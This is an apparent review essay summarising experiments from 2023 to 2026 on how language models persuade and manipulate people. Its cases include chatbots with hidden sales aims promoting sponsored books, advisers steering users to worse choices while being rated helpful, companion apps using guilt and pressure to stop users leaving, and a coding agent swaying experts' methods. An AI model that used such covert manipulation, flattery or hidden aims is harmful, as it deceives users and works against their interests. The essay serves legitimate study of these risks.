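These cases involved flattery, false reassurance and deception, not stepwise requests. Rewarding long conversations could in principle favour small, easy questions that lead to larger ones, but only an experiment could show whether it does.

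Averages are a poor way to detect such tactics. Suppose a model has 10,000 users, 200 of them susceptible, and a manipulative tactic raises approval among those 200 from 40% to 90%. Approval across all users rises by only 1 percentage point. On the company's dashboard this would look like a slight improvement in the product, and the developers would have to read conversations with susceptible users to find the cause.

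## Commitment and action in conversations with AI, 2025 to 2026

Commitment techniques aim to get people to act, but most early experiments on persuasion by language models measured only opinions. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies that compared models with human persuaders and found the two about equally persuasive on average. Only one of the 12 comparisons measured behaviour, in a quiz. In newer experiments, researchers have asked people to sign petitions and give away money, and in one they told a model to use small commitments.

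### Real petitions after a short chat

In April 2026 Kobi Hackenburg, Luke Hewitt and colleagues reported two experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They recruited 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. Participants first rated their support for a real petition and for the organisation behind it. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. Participants then had a text conversation with a language model, lasting about seven minutes on average. In the treatment groups, the researchers used the system prompt to instruct the model to persuade participants to sign without revealing that aim. In the control group, the model discussed a neutral subject such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

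Everyone then received the same invitation to sign. To sign, people had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and press a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step, and the signatures went to the real petitions. The bank chatbot experiment by Adam and colleagues measured only agreement and excluded participants who refused the first request. The petition experiments included people who refused the first request, and only 3% to 4% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a group.

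The first experiment, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants, and persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points. The second, in March 2026, had 9,950 participants and a gain of 19.7 points. A news report by Faisal (2026), *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, gives signing rates of about 21% and 40%, which fit the second experiment.

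Better strategies may not explain all of that increase. The same prompt to give information about the issue gained about 12 points in the first experiment and about 16 in the second. Between the experiments, the researchers added two newer models and two petitions on prominent issues.

Persuasion had less effect on acts that required money or effort. In the first experiment, participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could donate some of it to the organisation. The persuasive conversations increased the average donation by 8p. Participants could also raise money by clicking a button up to 100 times, and those in the treatment groups clicked about two more times than the others. That difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded the petition on child poverty.

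### The eight strategies

The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people for each and 2,000 in the control group. In one of these, commitment escalation, the model leads the person up what the researchers call "a ladder of increasingly specific verbal commitments". In a conversation about pigs, for example, it might ask whether farm animals deserve protection from needless suffering, then whether the person is willing to speak up for them, and finally whether they will promise to sign today.

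A closely related strategy used implementation intentions, which are plans that specify when, where and how someone will act, such as "when I finish dinner, I will phone my mother".

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Gain in signing over a neutral chat |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 points |
| Implementation intentions | Get the person to make a concrete plan | 21.2 points |
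| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a pledge | 20.6 points |
| Emotion, identity, regret, or information about impact (four strategies) | Stir empathy or outrage, describe the person as someone who acts on their values, evoke regret at doing nothing, or show what one person's action achieves | Between 16.2 and 20.6 points |
| Information about the issue | Build a case from facts and evidence | 16.2 points |

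The researchers cite Freedman and Fraser's foot-in-the-door experiments as a basis for commitment escalation, but a chatbot makes every request itself within a few minutes, and its early steps ask for statements rather than favours. Chartrand and colleagues found that people became less compliant when the same person made a second request immediately. The gain of 20.6 points doesn't contradict that finding, because it may partly reflect the chatbot's arguments for signing, which the people who chatted about recycling didn't hear. Chartrand's control group missed only the small request.

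### How much the commitments added

For every 1,000 people, commitment escalation produced about 206 more signatures than a neutral chat. Information about the issue, the weakest of the eight strategies, produced about 162 more. A campaign could therefore have chosen any of the eight and gained at least 160 signatures, nearly four-fifths of the gain from commitment escalation.

The 44 signatures could also be partly luck. The researchers found that the eight strategies differed overall (*p* = 0.002), but their test does not identify which ones differ. If about 42% of people signed after commitment escalation and 37% after information, with 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the gap is roughly 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval around the 4.4-point gap then runs from just above 0 to almost 9 points.

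On its own, the gap between commitment and information would be barely significant, because chance would produce one at least as large about 4% of the time. But eight strategies form 28 pairs, and a common correction for multiple comparisons divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to about 0.2%. This gap is far from meeting that threshold. The researchers' model also adjusts for people's prior support for the petition, which makes the estimates more precise, but probably not enough to change this result. By the same rough calculation, the 7.5-point gap between the combined strategy and information remains significant after the correction.

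Commitment escalation also did not clearly beat the other strategies as a group. The other seven averaged about 19.6 points, which was 1 point less, but the margin of error on that difference is about 3 points.

Even a clear lead would not have shown that people signed because they wanted to be consistent. A model instructed to seek commitments could still offer facts, tell a moving story or praise the person's answers. To isolate the effect of commitments, researchers could give two groups the same arguments in conversations of the same length and ask only one group for a pledge. If the pledge increased signing, two further tests could help explain why. Following Burger and Petty, researchers could have a different chatbot or a person make the final request, to see whether people felt obliged to the original requester. They could also ask people to support an unrelated cause some days later,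 as Freedman and Fraser did, to see whether the pledge had changed how they saw themselves.

The researchers asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they had experienced the psychological process behind each strategy. The strategies mostly scored highest on the process they were meant to trigger, so the models seem to have followed their instructions. But participants gave these ratings after deciding whether to sign a petition. Someone who has just signed may report feeling committed because they signed, as Bem's self-perception theory would predict.

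### Changing minds and getting signatures

The conversations that changed opinions most were not the most effective at getting signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18.

Neither correlation is significantly different from zero, but with so few conditions the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes a correlation harder to detect. The experiments therefore give no sign that opinion change predicts action, but they can't rule out a moderate link.

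The types of conversation that people reported learning more from also tended to change opinions more, with a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second. They did not tend to increase signing more, with correlations of −0.15 and −0.16. In the first experiment, the prompt to give information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen persuasive prompts, but the increases in signing were almost the same, at 12 and 13 points respectively.

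The explanation may be that the people whose opinions changed were mostly not the people who were moved to sign. The researchers counted anyone who had rated their agreement above 5 on a 7-point scale as an existing supporter. In an exploratory analysis, opinions changed mainly among the other participants, while signing rose mainly among supporters. Supporters had less room to move up the scale, but a further check suggested that this did not explain the pattern.

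Someone who has never thought about voting reform may discuss the petition, learn how the present system works and move from 3 to 4 on the scale, but still not want to give a campaign an email address. Someone who already favours reform but has never acted on it may need only a few minutes of encouragement to sign, with no change of opinion.

Commitment escalation seems well suited to someone who already supports the cause, because the model can begin with values they hold. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper likewise argued that self-perception applies to acts close to what a person already believes. Signing did rise mainly among supporters, but the researchers pooled all the strategies in that analysis, so the result isn't evidence for consistency in particular. The convenience of the online form can't explain the rise, because the control group had the same form.

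A campaign could therefore collect many more signatures without changing anyone's mind, and politicians could mistake the longer petition for a shift in public opinion.

### A fundraising contest won with information

Two months later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with skilled human persuaders in three experiments on political opinions. The humans included elite competitive debaters, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and professional canvassers. The models changed opinions more than every human group did, by 4.1 to 8.2 points on a 100-point scale.

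The fourth experiment measured donations. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants had a text conversation with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, without being told which, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. A control group had a neutral chat. The researchers prompted Claude to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. Their prompt did not mention commitments.

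People who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more on average than the control group, and people who talked to Claude gave about 21p more. The canvassers' gain is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.5p to 11.6p), so Claude's gain could be much more or less than three times as large. The 15p difference between Claude and the canvassers is much more certain (11p to 18p). The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with Claude, so much of the extra money came from larger gifts.

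This result shows that a model can strongly affect behaviour without being told to seek a commitment. It doesn't show that facts about impact work better than commitments, because the experiment had no group in which Claude used a commitment strategy. Giving away money also differs from signing a petition, and the experiment used a different charity and different participants.

Participants also rated their conversation partners on seven psychological processes like those in the petition experiment. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all of them, by 10.3 points for information about impact and by 12.6 for commitment escalation. Claude may have asked for small agreements anyway. But the researchers point out that people who felt convinced may have given their partner high marks for everything. If so, the similar ratings in the petition experiment are also a poor guide to what made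 people sign.

The canvassers were at a disadvantage because they had to type, whereas they normally talk to people in person. In one of the opinion experiments, the models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human message length and speed, the models lost their advantage over the debaters, who had by then received coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation also predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were accurate. The researchers did not test the same limits in the donation experiment, so the volume of Claude's messages may have mattered more than their content.

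In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Those from the donation experiment, which had taken place about four and a half months earlier, received a new £1 bonus and another chance to give. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this second decision. If the first gift had led people to see themselves as donors to Save the Children, they might have given more the second time. The result doesn't support a lasting change in self-image, though one gift of less than a pound is a weak test of that idea.

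The effects on opinions also faded, though not completely. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

### Appeals to consistency that nobody requested

In the petition experiment, the researchers told the model to seek commitments, but models can also appeal to consistency when a user only asks for advice. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user tell 20 models about being a lifelong member of one religion and feeling drawn to another, then ask for each model's thoughts. The prompts covered every pairing of 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, and did not tell the models to persuade.

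The researchers then examined 28 of the replies for Cialdini's principles of influence. They found commitment or consistency in 23, appeals to authority in 17, and social proof (pointing to what other people do) in nine. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, appealed to consistency by describing a move from Hinduism to the Bahá'í Faith as "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past". The researchers applied the commitment label mainly to suggestions of small first steps, such as reading a religious text or attending a service.

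A thoughtful friend might give the same advice. Attending one service lets people find out more before making a decision that could affect their whole family, and they can easily stop there. It could also draw them further in, but Israelsen and colleagues did not measure how anyone responded. Some replies used the same kinds of appeal to hold people back. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked a Catholic drawn to Buddhism whether they had explored Catholic contemplative traditions as thoroughly as ordinary Catholic practice.

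The researchers chose four replies for each score on a 7-point scale from strong discouragement to strong encouragement, so the sample contains more forceful replies than a typical user would see. The finding that 23 of the 28 replies contained these appeals therefore doesn't mean that 82% of all such replies do. Also, only one researcher identified the principles, and another reader might have classified the replies differently.

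Models told to persuade also often appeal to commitment. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes simulated social networks of 18 to 42 language models. One or two were told to argue for or against a policy, and the rest read their posts and could reply or pass them on. Another model sorted the persuaders' posts by Cialdini's principles, and human checkers judged 87% of its labels correct. Commitment and social proof were the most common principles in posts by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. GPT-4o used commitment more when it faced an opponent.

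The persuaders also wrote a plan before each post, and more than a quarter of the principles in their plans were missing from the posts. Commitment and social proof were among the principles most often left out. Someone who read only the plans would therefore overestimate how often other members saw these appeals. Since every reader in the network was a language model, the simulations can't show how people would react.

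Both studies use "commitment" broadly. A post such as "if you care about children, you should support this policy" appeals to a value the reader already holds. A commitment technique first gets the reader to say that they care about children, then uses that statement to support a request. The studies show that language models readily appeal to existing values, but not that they lead people through a sequence of agreements without being told to.

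### Companion apps and people who want to leave

Companion apps offer conversation with an AI friend or partner. Many earn money from advertising or subscriptions, so they benefit when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested what happens when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps and end each conversation with a farewell.

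The researchers classed 37.4% of the replies on five of the apps as emotionally manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. In some of the manipulative replies, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon, suggested that it would suffer, or hinted at something the user would miss. In a few, it pretended to hold the user back physically.

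The researchers then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral farewell or one of the manipulative replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average further time | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
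| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complaining that the user had not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than a neutral goodbye did. The reported figure of up to 14 times more engagement is high partly because people wrote an average of less than a quarter of a message after a neutral goodbye.

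A wish to be consistent does not easily explain these results. Someone who says "I'm going to head off now" has just stated an intention, and consistency should make them more likely to leave. Many people did try to follow through. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the person had written back, and in about three-quarters of them the person said again that they were leaving.

People might instead feel committed to a conversation because they have already spent time on it. De Freitas and colleagues tested something close to this in another experiment, with 1,160 people, by varying how long people chatted before saying goodbye. The promise of "one more thing" kept people in the conversation about as long after a 5-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. Ten extra minutes may be too little to create a sense of commitment, whereas some users of real companion apps return for months.

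The "one more thing" reply also resembles a foot-in-the-door request. The person agrees to hear a single remark, which seems a small favour, and then stays for several more messages. But nobody tested whether that first agreement made people stay, and curiosity is a simpler explanation. Everyone in the sample who wrote back to this message showed curiosity, often by asking what the companion wanted to say. In the questionnaires, curiosity helped explain the extra time people spent, while anger helped explain the extra messages they sent after the various tactics. Guilt and enjoyment explained neither. People described these feelings only after they had finished talking, so their answers are only suggestive evidence of why they stayed.

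The experiment also differed from ordinary use because the researchers told people when to say goodbye. Someone who was leaving to catch a train would have a stronger reason to ignore the reply. In a final experiment, participants read the replies without chatting first. They objected strongly to replies that were clingy or pretended to hold them back, and were more inclined to stop using an app that sent them. The "one more thing" message made people no more likely to say they would leave the app than a neutral goodbye did, so a company would have little commercial reason to drop it.

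### Whether these effects would carry over to ordinary life

Sceptics accept that models can persuade people in experiments, but doubt that they will have much influence elsewhere. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. A researcher can pay people to talk to a chatbot about voting reform, but a campaign has to interest people who could be watching television. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving would be useful, but too small to transform campaigning.

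*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* largely agrees, warning that such engagement may be hard to obtain outside a paid survey and that signing a petition takes little effort compared with getting vaccinated or changing one's diet. Participants earned about £12 an hour, so seven minutes of their attention cost about £1.40. With a gain of 19.7 percentage points, each additional signature cost roughly £7, not counting the rest of the survey.

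Suppose a charity texts 100,000 people and 1% of them complete a conversation with its chatbot. If the experimental results applied to those 1,000 people, information about the issue would produce about 162 extra signatures and commitment escalation about 206. If the charity used only information but got 2% of people to complete a conversation, it would gain about 324. The choice of strategy therefore matters much less than the number of people who take part. The people who reply might also differ from paid participants. Many would probably support the charity already, which could make them easier to mobilise, or they might have signed without a conversation.

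Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes the broader objection that political campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to these models, so if the models were as powerful as the experiments suggest, their effects should be visible by now. Tadepalli finds no evidence of them. This is a good argument against the idea that chatbots can talk almost anyone into anything, but a weaker one against modest effects, which are difficult to see without an experiment. For instance, researchers could detect the small effect of Facebook's 2010 reminder to vote only because some users saw no reminder.

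Getting people's attention is also much harder for some organisations than for others. A charity has to persuade strangers to start a conversation, but companion apps already have users who come to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes to discuss politics. A company that runs such a service could try a commitment strategy on its users without paying for their time, although they would have come for another purpose and might resent the attempt.

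Some people are already using AI to influence others. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites reports of extremist groups using it to recruit and state-backed workers using it to get jobs under false identities. The institute, which employs several of the researchers who worked on the petition and fundraising experiments, acknowledges that such cases don't show how effective the influence is. A charity could help measure this by randomly assigning visitors to its website to a chatbot that seeks small commitments, a chatbot that only gives information, or an ordinary petition form. None of the visitors would be paid to take part, and the charity could count all of them, including those who closed the chat after the first message.

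## Hidden cues and undisclosed aims in AI systems, 2023 to 2026

People in the petition experiments did not know that the chatbot had instructions to get their signature, but they could see that it was urging them to act. An AI system can also influence people without asking for anything, for example through the order of the options it lists or through advice that serves someone else. Researchers have tested several forms of this since 2023. Some call this priming, although their experiments have little in common with earlier ones that flashed words on a screen.

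### What comes closest to priming in a chatbot

A prime changes a person's response without giving them a reason for it. Most of what a chatbot writes is information or argument, which people can treat as a reason even when it is wrong or slanted, so it isn't priming.

The order of options is the clearest exception. A chatbot that recommends five hotels has to put one first, and a user who books that one would be unlikely to give its position in the list as a reason. Ballot position influences voters in the same way.

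The wording of a fact can also come close to priming. "Nine in ten patients survive" and "one in ten patients die" report the same fact. If a patient would accept an operation after reading one sentence but refuse it after reading the other, the wording has changed the decision. Psychologists usually call this framing. Unlike the words "Florida" and "bingo" in the walking experiments, these sentences are about the decision the patient is making.

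Examples are harder to classify because they can work as either suggestions or primes. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for gift ideas and it mentions a trowel. If they buy the trowel, they have followed a suggestion. If the mention puts gardening on their mind and they buy a novel set in a garden as a result, it has worked as a prime.

A chatbot's questions might also steer people. A shopping assistant that asks only about battery life could lead a customer to care more about batteries and less about price. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this possibility with simulated shoppers, so it provides no evidence about people.

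### Writing assistants with an opinion

Suggested text has received more attention than any of these. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others used an assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested ways to continue their sentences. The researchers had set the suggestions to favour one side. People who received suggestions in favour of social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as people who wrote alone, and their answers to a later survey were also more favourable. Suggestions against social media had the reverse effect.

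People may accept a suggested sentence just to finish sooner. If they had done only that, the suggestions would have changed their posts, but the survey would not have shown a change in their opinions.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, who wrote about subjects such as standardised testing and the death penalty. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Reading similar suggestions as ordinary text had a weaker effect than writing with the assistant.

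That comparison helps separate priming from other explanations. If the suggestions worked only by bringing certain ideas to mind, reading them should have been about as effective, so something about writing with the assistant must have added to the effect. Bem's self-perception theory offers one explanation, since people who accept a suggested sentence have in a sense written it and may infer their opinion from it. But working on an argument may be enough to make it more convincing, as the large dissonance retest suggested.

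The influence in these experiments is therefore best described as suggestion, combined with information and perhaps a small act of commitment. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards reduced this influence.

An AI assistant can influence people even when nobody has told it to promote a position. In a 2025 experiment with 118 people from India and the United States, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha found that AI suggestions made the Indian participants write more like the Americans. The assistant had no instructions to promote American culture, but its suggestions reflected patterns in its training text.

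### What people believe about an AI's motives

Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) used the word "priming" in the title of their paper on an experiment about expectations. The researchers had 310 people talk with the same AI mental health companion, after telling some that it had caring motives, others that it had manipulative motives, and the rest that it had no motives.

People told that the companion cared rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. Of this group, 88% came to see the companion as caring, while only 44% of those told that it was manipulative came to see it as manipulative.

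The researchers' statements created an expectation that affected how participants interpreted an ambiguous experience. This differs from the priming that psychologists studied in the walking experiments, because being told that an adviser is manipulative is a good reason to distrust it, and participants could have explained their low ratings by repeating what the researchers had said. With the more sophisticated of the systems tested, the expectation was also partly self-fulfilling, because people who expected a caring companion wrote more warmly and the model then replied more warmly.

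A company that advertises its app as a friend who cares might produce the same effect before the first message. The experiment suggests that a warning would influence people less than such an advertisement, because many people who try a pleasant chatbot will not believe it is manipulating them.

### Sponsored books

The system in that experiment had no hidden aim, whatever people had heard about it, but Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) gave a shopping assistant one in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. The 2,012 participants, all regular ebook readers, chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. One in five books in the search results was "sponsored", a status the researchers assigned at random. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

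| How participants looked for a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the promotion and no labels | 40.7% | 9.5% |

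Each participant was scored on the share of the books they named as promoted that were in fact promoted, and the detection score is the average across participants. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

Random choice would have produced about 20%. The first two rows show the effect of order alone. Being listed first had no detectable effect on the search page, but in the chat it raised selection to about 7 points above chance. Active promotion added another 34 points. The part of the experiment most like priming therefore had the weakest effect, while the large effect came from descriptions that people read and could have questioned.

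Models promoted the sponsored books mainly by expressing enthusiasm and linking them to the user's stated preferences. They also played down other books by adding caveats or describing them briefly and flatly. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the model did more of this. Salvi and colleagues note that this is only an association, because the models chose their own tactics. The promotional tactics they identified did not include priming or a sequence of small agreements.

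Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly promotional chatbot reported any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured, so the difficulty was in becoming suspicious at all. Instructing the models to hide the promotion lowered the share who reported bias to 14.6% but also made the models less persuasive, so a company would have to give up some sales to make its promotion less noticeable.

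It is unclear whether labels reduced sponsored choices. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, but with about 400 people in each group, the results are consistent with anything from no effect to a reduction of 12 points. The two groups also took part in separate studies, about two weeks apart. People in the labelled group may have scored low on detection because they saw the labels but did not think of openly declared sponsorship as bias.

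Participants could then give up their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had created real conviction. But the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and most people in every group preferred the dollar. Many may have cared little which book they got, which would have made them easy to steer. Most people who had wanted their book still wanted it after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. The share who kept theirs fell by about 5 points in the groups with active promotion and by about 1 point in the search group.

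### Bad advice that people found helpful

The sponsored books were random, so following the chatbot did not necessarily leave anyone worse off. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested advice that went against the user's interests. They gave 233 people three imaginary decisions each. Some people had financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and others had emotional ones, such as handling a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones, such as a subscription that was hard to cancel or a plan to avoid the friend.

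Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser and then rated them again. One adviser tried to help. Another had a hidden aim of promoting one of the worse options, and a third had the same aim plus a list of established psychological tactics. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the prompt expressed the aim as a score, with 100 points for getting the participant to choose the promoted option, 50 for another bad option and none for the best one.

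In the emotional decisions, people switched to a worse option 42.3% of the time with the second adviser, 41.5% with the third and 12.8% with the helpful one. In the financial decisions, people switched about 60% of the time with each of the advisers that had a hidden aim. The preprint gives both 28.3% and 35.8% for the helpful adviser in the financial decisions, but the gap is large with either figure. The published version of September 2026 reports a shift of up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones.

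The list of tactics made no clear difference. A model told only to reach a goal can already use flattery and selective facts, so naming them may add little. The experiment was also small, with roughly 115 decisions of each kind per adviser, so the tactics could have raised or lowered the rate of switching by more than 10 points without the researchers detecting it.

Most participants called their adviser helpful, including 86.8% of those who got financial advice from the second adviser. Some suggested, without being asked, that their adviser might have had another motive. Among those who got financial advice, 13.2% did so with the second adviser and 28.9% with the third. Using more tactics appears to make people more suspicious, but each group had about 38 people, so these percentages represent only 5 people and 11.

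These decisions were imaginary, so people had little reason to check whether a product existed. Someone spending their own money might read reviews elsewhere. But Sabour and colleagues also screened out people at risk of distress, who may be among the easiest to influence.

### Analysts who followed a coin toss

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested 50 professionals on a task in their own field, estimating the effects of policies from data. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommended whether to expand or end it.

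The work involved four choices of method, each with two defensible answers. One was whether to measure the harvest per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). A coin toss decided which answer the agent would favour for each choice, but the analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other answer.

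A coin toss determined which answer the agent favoured, and analysts chose that answer 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, they would have chosen it about half the time. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), Anthropic's own account of the study, contrasts this result with the common assumption that experts who delegate their work still make the important decisions.

The agent's influence on the final recommendation is less certain. In the planned analysis, its lean on that question had no statistically significant effect. In an unplanned analysis, the agent's randomly assigned leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which makes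 the registration a weaker safeguard than usual.

Among analysts who had already taken a side on a question of method, the rate of switching differed by 53 percentage points depending on whether the agent leaned towards or against that side. As a commitment, a preference mentioned to a coding agent is much easier to drop than a signed answer in the 1955 line-judging experiment, because nobody else hears it and either answer to the method question was respectable.

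The agent used arguments rather than priming. An analyst with an hour to finish could reasonably accept a sound argument for one of two acceptable methods, so no single decision was necessarily a mistake. The danger arises when many analysts use the same model. If its arguments favour one method, the analysts may all choose it, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's points when they justified their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Leaving the agent out doesn't show that they hadn't noticed its influence, because Herdağdelen and colleagues had asked for a justification, which consists of reasons. An analyst who writes that yield per hectare is easier to compare across farms has answered the question, wherever the argument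 came from. In terms of Doris's distinction between causes and reasons, the coin toss caused the choice, and the argument became the analyst's reason for it.

Other research gives reason to doubt experts' accounts of what influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers altered the prices on property listings. The prices influenced the judgements of estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience as much as those of students. The students admitted this influence, while the agents largely denied it and cited the property's features and their professional judgement.

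### Google DeepMind's study of 10,101 people

In March 2026 a team from Google published the largest of these studies. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using a method that also supplied results for the company's safety report on the model. They ran nine experiments, one in each country on each of three subjects:

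- In public policy, participants considered a national question, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition.
- In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one.
- In health, they compared two invented food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects.

About a third of the participants turned over cards that mainly supported one side. The rest exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had a hidden aim of promoting one side. For half of these people, the model also had instructions to use specific manipulative cues. For the other half, its instructions named no such cues and prohibited it from deceiving anyone or inventing information.

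The researchers looked for eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, blaming an out-group, making people doubt their sources, and making them doubt their own perception. The list does not include priming or commitment escalation, so the study provides little evidence about how either works in a conversation.

Participants gave their opinion before and after. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the promoted side moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. They counted it as flipped if someone who had leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. They then offered participants a chance to act. The percentages below come from the study's counts, and the odds ratios compare each version of the model with the cards.

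| Outcome | Cards | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and cues | Odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy** | | | | |
| Strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39 and 1.46 |
| Flipped belief | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 and 2.10 |
| Signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.25 and 1.34 |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 and 1.25 |
| **Finance** | | | | |
| Strengthened belief | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 and 4.76 |
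| Flipped belief | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 and 3.44 |
| Asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.16 and 1.20 |
| Invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38 and 1.52 |
| **Health** | | | | |
| Strengthened belief | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 and 1.04 |
| Flipped belief | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 and 1.42 |
| Asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.05 and 1.07 |
| Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02 and 1.16 |

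The finance task shows how an odds ratio can make an effect look larger. After talking to the model with cues, 713 people invested some of their bonus and 431 did not, or 1.65 investors for every non-investor. With the cards, 531 invested and 489 did not, or 1.09 investors for every non-investor. The odds ratio is 1.65 divided by 1.09, or 1.52, although the share who invested rose only from 52% to 62%.

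The model changed beliefs more than behaviour. It had statistically significant effects on only two behaviours, signing petitions and investing the bonus. In the health task, the version without cues was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's beliefs. Participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. The health cards also looked like customer reviews and were more persuasive than the cards in the other tasks.

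Since the cards were also one-sided, a ratio near 1 means that the model was about as persuasive as the cards, which may have changed people's minds too. A ratio of 3 or 4 in finance may be high partly because the cards were dull. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so results from one country don't reliably predict those in another.

### More manipulative cues, but not more influence

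The team had another language model search the policy conversations for the eight cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the persuading model was told to use them and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions had similar effects on policy opinions, petitions and donations, with no significant differences between them.

In finance, the version instructed to use cues was better at strengthening beliefs, and in health it was better at changing beliefs by either measure. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so they can't show that the cues were responsible. The instructions might have changed the health chatbot in other ways, such as making it more forceful or less repetitive.

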